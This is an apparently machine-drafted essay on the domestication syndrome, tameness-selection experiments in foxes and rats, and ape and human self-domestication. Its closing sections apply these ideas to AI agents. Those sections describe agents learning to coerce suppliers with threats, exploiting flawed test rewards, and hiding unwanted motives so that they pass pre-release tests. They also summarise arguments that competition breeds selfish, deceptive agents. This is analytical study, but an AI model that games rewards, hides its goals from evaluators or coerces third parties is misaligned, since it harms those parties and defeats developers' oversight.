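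Domestic mammals often have features that their wild relatives lack, such as floppy ears, curled tails, white patches, shorter faces and longer breeding seasons. Biologists call these features the domestication syndrome. Belyaev's fox experiment seemed to explain the syndrome, because some of the foxes developed these features although the breeders had selected only for behavior. Trut reports that white patches came first, in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails.

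*The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) describes a possible mechanism involving neural crest cells, which migrate through the early embryo and contribute to glands, bone, cartilage and fur color. If selection for tameness reduced the number of migrating cells, it could change all of these at once. Whether tameness and these physical changes are really linked matters because Wrangham treats similar features in human skeletons as a sign that our ancestors lost reactive aggression.

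*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced Belyaev's animals to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. The Canadian breeders had deliberately bred for white markings, and some of their foxes had floppy ears as adults. A photograph from 1922 shows the promoter holding one of the foxes. Most of the supposed side effects therefore existed before Belyaev began breeding for tameness.

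Lord and colleagues also proposed three requirements for counting a feature as part of the syndrome. It must appear or spread rapidly when selection for tameness begins, it must be significantly more common in the selected population, and tamer individuals within that population must be more likely to have it. They found no species in which any proposed feature met all three. White patches appeared in 12 percent of the selected foxes and 1 percent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 and 1 percent. Ears that stayed floppy past three weeks of age appeared in only 0.23 and 0.17 percent. Nobody had shown that the foxes with these features were tamer than the rest of their line. Because both populations descended from few animals, chance alone could have produced even large genetic differences between them.

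Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* that some points about the foxes' origins were valid, but that the requirements were too restrictive and excluded features nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the supporting studies used the wrong wild animal for comparison. One study of brain size, for example, compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses.

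*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* points out that features of the syndrome also appeared in the foxes Belyaev's institute bred for aggression. This is another difficulty for his explanation, because it means that something in the lives of caged animals other than selection for tameness probably contributed.

The behavioral result is much more secure. The founders may have been tamer than wild foxes, but Kukekova (2012) notes that most farm foxes still met people with fear and aggression after more than a century of captive breeding. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ genetically in their social development, but attribute the rapid change to a friendly tendency that some founders already had and that selection made common. If so, it is harder to say how quickly selection could tame a truly wild population,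 but the finding that tameness responds to selection still holds. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because lines of both foxes and rats changed in the direction their breeders chose.

### What the tests left out

The breeders selected foxes and rats by how they reacted to a person. An animal's score did not depend on whether it killed prey or how it treated others of its own species, so any change in those behaviors would be a correlated response.

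Researchers often measure predatory attack in rats by whether a rat kills a mouse. *Killing behaviors in rodents* traces the method to 1954, when the neurobiologist Pierre Karli housed rats and mice together and noticed that only some of the rats killed. Nikulina (1991), in *Neural control of predatory aggression in wild and domesticated animals*, found that many generations of selection for tameness had greatly reduced rats' defensive behavior toward people but had not changed their predatory aggression. Insofar as predation can stand in for proactive aggression, this is close to the combination Wrangham describes in humans.

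A drug experiment supports the separation between reactive and predatory aggression. In *Role of 5HT1A receptors in a variety of kinds of aggressive behavior*, Nikulina, Avgustinovich and Popova gave wild and tame rats ipsapirone, which activates one type of serotonin receptor. The drug suppressed the aggression that rats show after an electric shock, which is clearly reactive, but had no effect on predatory attack in either group.

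Brain chemistry is a poor guide to what selection will do. Nikulina found that experimentally raising serotonin stopped rats, mice, mink and silver foxes from killing. Yet tame rats did not kill less, although selection for tameness had also raised serotonin in parts of their brains. *Phenotypic differences in behavior, physiology and neurochemistry*, however, reports lower brain serotonin in the tame rats. Trut found higher serotonin in tame foxes, but given the conflicting results in rats, we cannot tell from that alone whether tame foxes are less inclined to kill.

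The tame line became less aggressive toward other rats, though apparently not in the early generations. After 13 to 19 generations, tame males fought other males in an unfamiliar cage about as much as males from the aggressive line. After about 70 generations, researchers housed males alone for a week and then put a lighter, unfamiliar Wistar male into each cage for five minutes. Tame males took longer to attack than unselected males or males from the aggressive line, attacked less often, and spent a larger share of their aggressive time in sideways threat postures, which cause no injury.

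But the tame rats could still fight. When the intruder came from the aggressive line, the researchers detected no difference between tame and aggressive residents, though with only about seven animals per group they could have missed a moderate one. Breeding rats to attack people had an even narrower effect. Males from that line were no more aggressive toward a Wistar intruder than unselected males, and on neutral ground they spent less time in confrontations.

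The rat results fit the idea that different kinds of reactive aggression are more closely linked to each other than to predatory aggression. Attacking an intruder and biting a glove are both reactions to a challenge or threat, whereas killing mice is predatory. Selection against biting the glove eventually reduced males' attacks on intruders too, but mouse-killing stayed the same.

Evidence on how the foxes treated each other is mostly anecdotal. Trut writes that tame pups, tested in groups, snarled fiercely at one another while competing for the handler's attention. Tameness toward people evidently did not remove rivalry between the pups, and it may have given them something new to compete for. Her account doesn't show whether they were more or less hostile to each other than unselected pups would have been.

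### Dogs and the choice of target

Dog breeders have often wanted an animal that is safe with its owner and dangerous to something else. A livestock guard dog should leave sheep alone but confront a wolf. A hound should pursue game and then let the hunter take it. People who bred dogs for fighting wanted them to attack other dogs but tolerate a handler's grip during a fight. Such dogs exist, so low aggression toward handlers is compatible with high aggression toward other targets.

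Lord and colleagues describe how breeders create working lines by starting with dogs that already show a useful behavior, such as herding or not killing livestock, and breeding from the best examples. Behavior can change within a few generations, and it took only three in one study that began with nervous dogs. Breeders also seem able to weaken part of a predatory sequence, since a good sheepdog stalks and chases sheep but doesn't kill them.

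Inheritance only partly explains how any particular dog behaves. Guard-dog puppies often grow up among the animals they will protect, and owners train hounds and fighting dogs as well as breed them. Separating the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing and training would require an experiment like the fox transplants, or at least raising puppies of different breeds in the same way.

One incident in the fox experiment resembled guarding. In 1974 Trut moved into a house with an elite fox called Pushinka, who had never been truly aggressive toward a person. One evening in July, while Trut sat outside, Pushinka heard footsteps, ran toward the night guard and barked like a guard dog. She stopped when Trut spoke calmly to the guard. One episode cannot establish a trait, but it shows that a fox from a line bred for friendliness to people could still threaten a person it did not recognize.

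Breeding dogs to attack a particular target is different from breeding them for a particular kind of aggression. A fighting dog that attacks another dog on sight may gain nothing by it, and a guard dog that rushes at a wolf is responding to a threat. Either dog could be highly reactive toward one target and mild toward another. Hunting dogs are closer to the proactive kind, because they pursue prey that has not provoked them, but even they don't threaten anyone to get a concession.

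Comparing dogs with wolves covers a longer period than the fox and rat experiments, but it doesn't by itself show which differences domestication caused. Wolves generally avoid people while most dogs accept them, though dogs still hunt and fight. The wolf population that gave rise to dogs is extinct, as Lord and colleagues point out, and modern wolves have had their own evolutionary history since the split. A difference could therefore have arisen in either lineage, or before domestication began. Some of the strongest genetic signs of selection in dogs also involve starch digestion rather than behavior, which suggests that adapting to human food mattered as well as tameness.

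By inference, selection among AI agents also acts on what the selector tests. A company that replaces agents for insulting customers is much like the experimenter with the glove, because it tests for insults and not for planned threats. If the company also keeps the agents that win the best terms from suppliers, without checking how they do it, it selects for two things at once, as a breeder of guard dogs does.

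## Bonobos, humans and the self-domestication hypothesis

In the fox and rat experiments, people chose which animals would breed. The self-domestication hypothesis proposes that a species can lose reactive aggression without a breeder if its most aggressive members leave fewer offspring. Researchers have applied it to both bonobos and humans. According to Wrangham (2018), humans and chimpanzees have a high propensity for proactive (planned) aggression, but bonobos do not. If both species did domesticate themselves, losing reactive aggression doesn't by itself determine what happens to proactive aggression.

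### The bonobo hypothesis

Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives. Their ancestors separated about 0.9 to 2.1 million years ago, after a dry period let some of them cross the Congo River. Male chimpanzees outrank females, sometimes force them to mate, and attack neighboring groups. Bonobo females often outrank males, and neighboring bonobo groups can spend days together.

Brian Hare, Victoria Wobber and Wrangham proposed in *The self-domestication hypothesis* (2012) that bonobos became less aggressive because they competed less for food. Wrangham, in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021), describes how this could have happened. Gorillas don't live in the bonobos' range, so ancestral bonobos could eat foods that gorillas would otherwise have taken. That let them gather in larger parties, where females could join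 forces against aggressive males and choose their mates more freely. The most aggressive males then fathered fewer offspring. Wrangham notes that nobody has devised a test of this ecological explanation.

*Drivers of female power in bonobos* reports that 85 percent of female coalitions targeted males. In two communities between 2016 and 2018, at most 2 of 57 female coalitions against males injured the victim, but males sometimes stay away from other members of their community for weeks.

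The hypothesis also relies on anatomy. Bonobos have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than chimpanzees, and many domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in similar ways. Chimpanzees resemble gorillas more closely than bonobos do, which suggests that bonobos changed more after the two species split. Hare, Wobber and Wrangham regard many of the bonobo features as by-products of selection against aggression, so this part of the argument depends on the disputed domestication syndrome.

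### Counting fights

Hare and colleagues also argued that in bonobos "male aggression towards females and other males hurts fitness", meaning that aggressive males leave fewer offspring, a claim that observers can check.

*Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing three bonobo communities at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with two chimpanzee communities at Gombe, in Tanzania. Observers followed one male at a time and recorded every aggressive act he committed or suffered.

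| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Males followed | 12 | 14 |
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts | 521 | 654 |
| Median acts per hour | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Median acts per hour with physical contact | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Share of acts by males against females | 3.1% | 32.3% |
| Share of acts by females against males | 15.7% | 1.8% |
| Share of the followed males' attacks that involved a male coalition | 1.0% | 13.2% |

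Male bonobos were involved in aggression 2.8 times as often as male chimpanzees, and in aggression with physical contact 3.0 times as often. Male bonobos rarely attacked females, as the hypothesis predicts, but they often fought each other, almost always without allies.

In both chimpanzees and bonobos, males that used more contact aggression also mated more often with females whose sexual swellings were largest, a sign that the females were probably near ovulation. When the researchers included chases and charges, the link remained clear in chimpanzees, but the bonobo estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The two bonobo males with the highest rates of contact aggression fathered 80 percent of the offspring sired by males in the study. High-ranking males fight more and mate more, so these results don't prove that fighting itself leads to more offspring. They are still hard to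 reconcile with strong selection against male aggression in living bonobos.

Other comparisons give different results. Shibata and Furuichi found more contact aggression among male chimpanzees at Kalinzu, in Uganda, than among male bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They studied one group of each species. Both comparisons of wild apes used eastern chimpanzees. Wrangham cites reports that western chimpanzees are less aggressive and have shorter skulls, and suggests that they may have domesticated themselves too.

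Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied a much larger sample of 189 apes in 22 zoo groups. They found no overall difference between the species in total or contact aggression. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees, whereas male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive and directed more of their aggression at males. Groups of the same species varied widely. Two bonobo groups and one chimpanzee group were among the most aggressive, and the three least aggressive groups were also two bonobo groups and one chimpanzee group.

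Zoos give bonobos and chimpanzees regular food and similar surroundings, so a large inherited difference in everyday aggression should still be visible there. Its absence counts against the hypothesis, as Bryon and colleagues argue. The result is less decisive for males alone, because the estimate of their total aggression was lower in bonobos, though the margin of error included no difference. Zoo apes also have no neighboring groups to raid, so the study could not compare the violence chimpanzees are best known for.

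### Frequent fights and rare killings

Hare told The New York Times (2024) that the Mouginot study was "worth its weight in gold" and that parts of the hypothesis needed refinement. But he argued that the important difference remained: "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." The 2012 paper had already described bonobo aggression as less severe, so this was only partly a retreat. His argument still leaves the claim that aggressive males have fewer offspring without support.

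More recent observations mostly support Hare's contrast. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) describes a very large chimpanzee community at Ngogo, Uganda, that had split permanently into two groups by 2018. One group then repeatedly attacked the other, and at least 24 chimpanzees have died, including seven adult males.

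The closest known bonobo case is much less clearly a deliberate killing. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2024 one male and four females at Kokolopori attacked a female from a neighboring community. Fifteen minutes after the conflict began, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying the victim's 52-day-old daughter. An adolescent male later handled the infant roughly and dropped her, and an adult female then carried her and moved her toward a nipple. The infant died the next day. Her death is the first of this kind documented in bonobos. Nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and the researchers consider her death a by-product of the attack on her mother.

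Bonobos fight often but rarely kill, and the two behaviors may involve different kinds of aggression. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that most aggression within groups may be reactive, while some chimpanzee killings may be proactive. If so, bonobos have a lot of reactive aggression and little proactive aggression, the reverse of humans. That would make them a poor example of self-domestication.

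Neither ape study tested this classification. A male bonobo who attacks a rival to get near a female may be acting for gain, even if the attack is brief and unplanned. Apes may also fight rarely for reasons other than a mild temperament. Chimpanzees, for example, may avoid fights because a rival can return with allies, an explanation biologists study with the Hawk-Dove game. To measure how prone apes are to reactive aggression, researchers would have to compare how they respond to similar provocations, as the fox breeders did with a human hand. Both teams call for research that separates the two kinds of aggression.

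### Signs of self-domestication in humans

The argument for human self-domestication starts with fossils. The earliest known fossils of our species' lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old. Wrangham notes that they have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than earlier humans. Bodies later became lighter, faces narrower, and men and women more alike. Archaeologists use several of these changes to recognize domestic animals from their bones. Brain size does not fit the pattern as well, because it fell only in about the last 30,000 years.

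The fossils are indirect evidence. Wrangham accepts that the changes could be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression, and Lord and colleagues' criticism of the domestication syndrome makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Zanella and colleagues found some genetic support, linking changes in the activity of the gene BAZ1B in modern humans to slower formation and migration of neural crest cells. But that finding concerns a proposed mechanism for the syndrome and doesn't show how often ancient people attacked each other.

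People today fight far less often than chimpanzees or bonobos. In one comparison Wrangham cites, one-on-one fights within groups were 100 to 1,000 times rarer among humans. But humans have evolved separately from those apes for millions of years, and Wrangham points out that the relevant comparison is between our species and earlier humans, whose behavior nobody can observe.

Wrangham calls the direct evidence on changing aggressiveness inconclusive, because injuries to fossil skulls are hard to interpret. Beier and colleagues found head injuries in about 5 percent of fossils from both *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, our close relatives, who lack the supposed signs of domestication. But hunting accidents and fights can leave similar marks, and the lighter skulls of *Homo sapiens* may have broken more easily.

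### How killing could make people less aggressive

In most primates that live in groups with several males and females, the strongest male gains the top rank by defeating the others one at a time, and then gets more food and matings. A weaker tendency toward reactive aggression could not easily spread under these conditions, because a male who did not respond to challenges would lose his rank.

Mobile hunter-gatherers have no such top male. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called their arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because a coalition of ordinary members controls anyone who tries to dominate them. The group may begin with ridicule or a reprimand, then exclude the offender, and kill him if he persists. Often the group chooses an executioner in advance, typically one of the victim's relatives, who kills him in an ambush. Boehm argued that such executions selected against aggressive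 men over many generations, and Wrangham extended the idea.

The execution hypothesis holds that killing made humans gentler, which seems paradoxical because the killers survived and had children. Wrangham answers that killers and victims relied on different kinds of aggression. The typical victim used reactive aggression against anyone who challenged him. His killers used proactive aggression, choosing a time and place where he could hardly fight back. Because the two kinds have partly different biological mechanisms, executions could reduce reactive aggression while proactive aggression remained high.

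The difference in sensitivity to payoff may also help explain who was executed. A man who uses violence only when he expects to gain from it can save himself by stopping once sanctions short of execution show him that the group has turned against him. A man who lashes out at every challenge is less able to respond to those warnings, so he would be more likely to continue until the group killed him.

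But schemers could be executed too. Wrangham writes that once a coalition could safely kill the strongest man, it could kill anyone else, including people with a reputation for being selfish or causing trouble. A man who killed without the group's approval could become its next target. Planned violence would go unpunished mainly when the group supported it or did not discover who was responsible.

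### Why chimpanzees did not follow the same path

Chimpanzees also kill members of their own groups, so the execution hypothesis has to explain why their males remain domineering. Wrangham examined Boehm's collection of 13 severe gang attacks on adult males. In seven, the victim died at once or within days. Top-ranking males led or joined such attacks more often than they were victims, although Boehm had thought that the attackers singled out bullies.

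The attacks also showed little sign of planning. Observers saw five of them from the beginning, and in four the victim had approached his attackers. The exception was the death of a top male called Pimu in 2011, when the attackers took advantage of a fight that had already started. Pimu bit a rival while the two were grooming, and the rival bit him back. Nine minutes into the fight, after the rival had left, four other males arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu. They continued on and off for more than two hours, and their leader became the new top male.

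When chimpanzees raid their neighbors, they travel quietly, stop to listen and stalk a victim before attacking. Wrangham argues that they can do this without language because every outsider is a potential target. To kill a member of their own group, they would have to agree on a victim, but they cannot tell each other whom they want to kill or arrange to meet later. Human language made such conspiracies possible, so men who would each lose a fight with a bully could safely kill him together.

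This explanation depends on language developing before self-domestication began. Some researchers propose the opposite order, in which greater tolerance allowed complex language to evolve. Wrangham acknowledges that nobody has explained why our ancestors would have developed better language than Neanderthals before becoming tamer. The two changes could have reinforced each other once they started, but that does not show which came first.

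### Rival explanations

Wrangham reviewed nine explanations for reduced reactive aggression or increased cooperation in humans. These four are among the main alternatives to execution.

| Explanation | How reactive aggression would fall | Wrangham's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Mate choice | Women choose less aggressive men, who invest more in their children | Before men became milder, aggressive men could force women to mate |
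| Partner choice | People refuse to hunt or gather with a bully, so he gets less food | The bully can take food from others |
| Self-control | Larger brains help people restrain their impulses | A man with good self-control could still gain by attacking challengers |
| Cultural group selection | Groups with norms that limit internal conflict defeat other groups | Societies with more war tend to have more violence between their own members |

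The first two explanations do not account for what stops a strong man from ignoring other people's choices. Mate choice has some indirect support. One study found that men were relatively short in societies where women had higher status, which could mean that women who are free to choose put less weight on fighting ability. But the study covered people whose aggression had presumably already fallen. Wrangham accepts that mate and partner choice could have contributed once coalitions had brought bullies under control.

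The objection to the self-control explanation is about what selected for restraint, not whether people have it. In *Human Social Evolution*, Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020) go further and reject the comparison with domestic animals. They argue that humans evolved greater flexibility and a form of emotional control that depends on social life, and that our evolution was more like that of other social mammals than that of domesticated ones. If so, people might still have strong aggressive impulses but be better at controlling them.

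Cultural group selection means that customs spread because groups that follow them do better than other groups. Wrangham doubts that culture was sophisticated enough 300,000 years ago to have started self-domestication this way, although it may later have spread norms for punishing bullies. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson has criticized Wrangham's own account in an essay whose title describes it as *group selection in every way except using the words*. The dispute matters because killing a bully benefits the whole group, including people who took no risk. If the risk was substantial, selection within the group would favor those who left the killing to others. Wrangham assumes that a well-planned killing was safe enough for the killers to benefit anyway.

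The explanations also imply different things about proactive aggression, although their proponents mostly did not set out to explain it. Women and hunting partners could reject a man if they discovered that he planned violence against them, so choice of mates or partners might reduce both reactive and proactive aggression. Greater self-control could reduce outbursts while making people better at planning attacks. Competition between groups could favor planned attacks on outsiders. These are inferences, but they show that evidence for falling reactive aggression does not, on its own, support the execution hypothesis.

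### The thin record of executions

Observers have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and aggressive bullies were common victims. But the practice has usually disappeared quickly, so there are few detailed accounts. Wrangham says researchers still need to calculate what execution rate would have produced the observed changes. No known evidence shows what the rate was 300,000 years ago.

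The execution rate need not have been high. Suppose groups executed 1 percent of men before they had children, and the victims were on average one standard deviation more reactively aggressive than other men. Average reactive aggression would fall by about 0.01 standard deviations among future fathers, and by half as much among all parents, because only men were executed. If 40 percent of the variation were heritable, it would fall by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. Over 1,000 generations, or roughly 25,000 years, that would add up to two standard deviations if the conditions stayed the same.

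Such a small pressure is also easy to cancel. If each additional standard deviation of reactive aggression gave a man 1 percent more children, the decline would stop. To tell whether executions reduced reactive aggression, researchers would therefore need to know the execution rate, how many children aggressive men had before they were executed, and how many such men were never punished.

In *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, Del Savio and Mameli (2020) question whether executions deserve so much emphasis. Ridicule and ostracism could also have reduced aggressive men's success, and coalitions of women may have mattered too. They add that some of the change could have been cultural, with people becoming less likely to copy domineering individuals. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that ostracism works without the threat of execution. Killing may also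 be safer for the group than milder punishment, because a living bully can take revenge.

That reply is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Wrangham acknowledges that nobody appears to have formally modeled when subordinates benefit from killing a dominant male in advance. The execution hypothesis explains more of the supposed pattern than its rivals do, because it accounts for both what defeated the strongest men and why only one human species changed, but the executions it depends on have not been measured.

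### Did proactive aggression increase or merely survive?

Wrangham's statements about proactive aggression differ in strength. In the 2019 review, he calls its relationship to docility unknown and says only that it "can remain high" while reactive aggression declines, which suggests that proactive aggression was not selected against. In the Harvard Gazette interview from the same year, he says that breeders can produce rats with especially high proactive and low reactive aggression, and that this "is what happened in human evolution". This can be read as the stronger claim that selection increased proactive aggression.

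Comparisons between species support the weaker claim better. Humans and chimpanzees both carry out planned group killings, so their common ancestor may have done so too. In that case, humans could have kept the tendency without becoming more prone to planned aggression than their ancestors, while bonobos lost most of it. Humans and chimpanzees may also have developed the tendency separately. Fossils cannot rule this out because they do not show whether an ancient ape planned its attacks.

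Proactive aggression might still have needed some selection in its favor to persist if it was as closely linked genetically to reactive aggression as the Quebec twin data suggest. But those data come from modern children, and the link may have been different in their distant ancestors. The tame Novosibirsk rats show that predatory aggression can survive without such selection, but not that it can increase without it.

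Planned violence could also have brought direct benefits. Men who helped kill a bully might have gained food or mates that he had controlled, and successful raids on neighbors might have brought similar gains. But the disadvantages of unapproved violence would have worked against an increase in planned violence. Such an increase is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it occurred.

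## What does the selecting among AI agents

In Wrangham's account of human evolution, selection came mostly from coalitions that killed domineering men. AI agents go through at least five stages of selection, and the people choosing at each stage have different goals and information. A business may find a use for threats that the developer tried to remove, so the outcome depends on how strong and how frequent selection is at each stage. The speeds in this table are rough.

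| Stage | What varies | What later agents inherit | Who or what chooses | Speed | What the chooser can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Patterns of behavior within a model | Adjusted weights | An automated reward that developers designed | Many updates a day | A score for each attempt |
| Tests before release | Candidate models | The approved model's weights and training methods | The developer | Weeks to months | Behavior in test situations, sometimes internal activity |
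| Customers' purchases | Models and agents on sale | Designs that earn money or that rivals imitate | Customers | Minutes to switch, longer under contract | Price, quality and their own experience |
| Businesses' configurations | Instructions, tools and memory | Files copied into the next version | Managers, or software that ranks results | Hours to weeks | Revenue, costs and complaints |
| Contests between agents | Strategies | Winners' settings, memory and records | The result itself, and owners who copy winners | Seconds to days per contest | Wins and losses |

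### Training rewards

Much of an agent's behavior comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats this as selection among "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it.

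The main example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for satisfying a reward model, a separate model that rates its work. An agent motivated to write correct code doesn't earn the maximum reward, because it could score higher by also passing tests that contain errors. Whenever breaking an instruction earns more than following it, training works against the motivation the developer intended.

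The same reasoning applies to a purchasing agent rewarded only for the price it obtains. Training would strengthen threats that lower the price. An insult that left the price unchanged would not raise the reward, and one that ended the negotiation would lower it. Rewarding only results therefore favors proactive over reactive aggression, provided threats work on the suppliers in training. If a reward model also scores the messages and penalizes threats heavily enough, only the threats it fails to detect keep their advantage.

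Training can strengthen only behavior that the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning to exploit flaws in their rewards, because they never tried the behavior that would have been rewarded. Those models stay closer to what they learned from human text. Human text contains many threats, so a model might soon try one, although training it to be helpful makes that less likely.

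Rewarding profitable threats might not produce an agent that calculates whether each threat will be profitable. Mallen and Shlegeris describe several motivations that could all earn the highest reward in training. An agent might pursue reward itself, or pursue it in order to be deployed because it has some long-term goal. It might also have a mix of narrower motivations, such as a habit of mentioning regulators whenever a supplier hesitates. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, points out that these motivations can produce the same behavior in training and very different behavior afterward. An agent that habitually mentions regulators might keep threatening suppliers who have nothing left to concede. It would fail the payoff test for proactive aggression, even though the habit spread because it was profitable.

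### Tests before release

Developers usually test a trained model before they decide whether to release it, retrain it or abandon it. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that this makes it harder for unwanted patterns to survive, because behavior that earns reward in training can fail the tests. For example, developers can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that pursues reward accepts, which shows the developers what to remove, but a model that wants influence after its release may decline and pass the test. Retraining or abandoning models that fail can therefore select for concealment as well as for good conduct.

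The kinds of aggression a test removes also depend on the kinds it provokes. A few insulting messages may set off an outburst, whereas planned coercion requires time and a counterpart with something to lose. Tests built around short conversations will therefore probably remove more reactive than proactive aggression.

### Customers and businesses

Customers choose among finished products, whose traits pass to later models indirectly. A popular model earns money that its developer can spend on a successor, and competitors imitate it. A customer insulted by an agent knows about it and can leave. But when an agent makes a threat on a customer's behalf, the target is usually someone else, such as a supplier, who has no say in which agent the customer buys. A customer who notices only that costs have fallen will mistake the coercion for good service.

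Businesses can also change an agent without changing its model. Suppose a retailer gives 40 copies of its purchasing agent slightly different instructions, runs them for a week, and bases the next 40 sets on the four that achieved the lowest costs. One set might tell the agent to remind suppliers of what they stand to lose. That instruction could lead the agent to make threats, and be kept because the threats lowered costs, even if nobody at the company asked for a threat or read one.

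In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note that Charles Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious" selection, in which people change a breed simply by favoring certain animals. The retailer would be selecting for threats unconsciously in Darwin's sense.

Software can do much of the selecting. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes techniques that repeatedly vary and select an agent's standing instructions, its users' prompts or entire models. People still set the benchmark, but they don't have to examine every version that scores well. They may therefore know less about how the selected versions behave than a fox breeder knew about the foxes.

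### Contests between agents

Selection can also act through direct competition, as when two trading agents pursue the same deal or two military agents fight in a simulation. Hammond and colleagues suggest that human evolution plausibly favored dispositions that make conflict more likely, including vengefulness, aggression, deception and spite toward outsiders. They think competitive training could favor the same dispositions in AI systems, particularly if developers judge each agent by how it performs relative to others or have several agents control a limited resource.

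Relative scoring can reward harm that brings the agent no direct benefit. Suppose *N* agents compete, and one of them gives up *c* points to inflict a loss of *h* points on a single rival. Its lead over the average of the others changes by

*h* / (*N* − 1) − *c*

If an agent loses 1 point by harming a rival that loses 3, its lead grows by 2 points in a two-agent contest. Among ten agents, its lead over the average of the other nine shrinks by about 0.67, because harming one rival lowers that average by only about 0.33. Selection by relative score therefore favors this sort of harm mainly in two-agent contests and small markets. Companies that copy the agents with the highest absolute profit would discard this agent, because its own score falls.

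Hammond and colleagues' report lists reactive and proactive dispositions together, though the two could evolve in different directions. Contests that reward only victory would favor vengefulness if it deterred attacks and select against it if it wasted resources.

In some contests, the results determine which agents keep operating, without anyone choosing. An agent that loses its trading budget stops operating, and one that earns more can pay for more copies of itself if its owner allows it. Memory can make agents change faster. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that agents' motivations will evolve during deployment as agents get better at remembering, communicating with each other and controlling their own learning.

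### Hendrycks's argument for selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that competition will make AI agents selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces under pressure will weaken their safety measures. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and the conditions under which it produces cooperation are unlikely to hold between humans and advanced AI.

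The first premise rests on a story about delegation that Hendrycks calls hypothetical. Companies start by checking an agent's work. After months without a correction, they stop checking to save money. They then give the agent vaguer goals, bank accounts, control over other agents, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate this much lose business to those that do. Competitors copy the designs that succeed, and because software can produce a new generation in minutes, large changes could happen within a few years.

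The part of the argument most relevant to coercion concerns side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. An agent under orders never to break the law has fewer options than one that may break it when the expected fine is smaller than the profit. If *A* is the set of actions open to the constrained agent, and *B* contains all of those actions plus some illegal ones, then the best payoff available in *B* is at least as high as the best in *A*:

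max over *B* ≥ max over *A*

The less constrained agent may behave identically on most days and do better on the few days when breaking the law pays.

This reasoning closely fits proactive aggression, because the agent uses its extra option only when it expects to gain. It gives no reason to expect reactive aggression, since an agent that lashes out regardless of the consequences isn't choosing the best option from a larger set. If Hendrycks is right about the selection pressure, the resulting agents should be more like humans as Wrangham describes them than like animals that are violent in general.

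The inequality assumes that the agent judges its options well, but an agent that underestimates the risk of a lawsuit could do worse with more freedom. It also assumes that other parties treat constrained and unconstrained agents the same. Suppliers who know that an agent can threaten them may charge it more or refuse to deal with it, so a constraint that everyone can verify may be worth money. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest when other parties cannot tell which agents are constrained.

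Selfishness is also broader than coercion. Most of the traits Hendrycks expects, such as deception and power-seeking, don't require a threat.

### The reply that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimum conditions for natural selection but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They rely on a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The most important one for them is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Blind selection favors whatever survives, which is usually whatever preserves itself and pursues resources. People can select for the opposite traits, as dog breeders did when they refused to breed from animals that bit people.

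AI is domesticated if domestication means human control of reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and copied itself. Developers also try to remove models that show signs of deceit or dominance, which puts those traits at a disadvantage.

Boudry and Friederich add that companies share innovations widely and sometimes redesign systems from scratch. Lines of descent become tangled, and they think natural selection then explains less of what happens. This is a fair objection to treating AI models as if they were species, but it is less reassuring about a single profitable trait, because sharing can make the trait spread faster. Antibiotic resistance spreads faster because bacteria pass the genes for it between unrelated lineages. A negotiating prompt that works could move between companies in the same way.

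Their best historical evidence comes from aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. An airline that neglects safety can lose passengers and face large claims, as Pan Am did after the 1988 bombing of a flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures. Competition can reward restraint when customers, courts and regulators demand it.

But airline passengers choose the airline and bear the danger themselves. A supplier threatened by a buyer's agent did not choose that agent, so customer demand protects the supplier much less. Boudry and Friederich's other example, nuclear power, is a closer comparison, because people living near a reactor often have little choice about who runs it. The nuclear industry's safety record improved under strict regulation. By analogy, rules and lawsuits could protect suppliers from coercive agents, but market demand alone might not.

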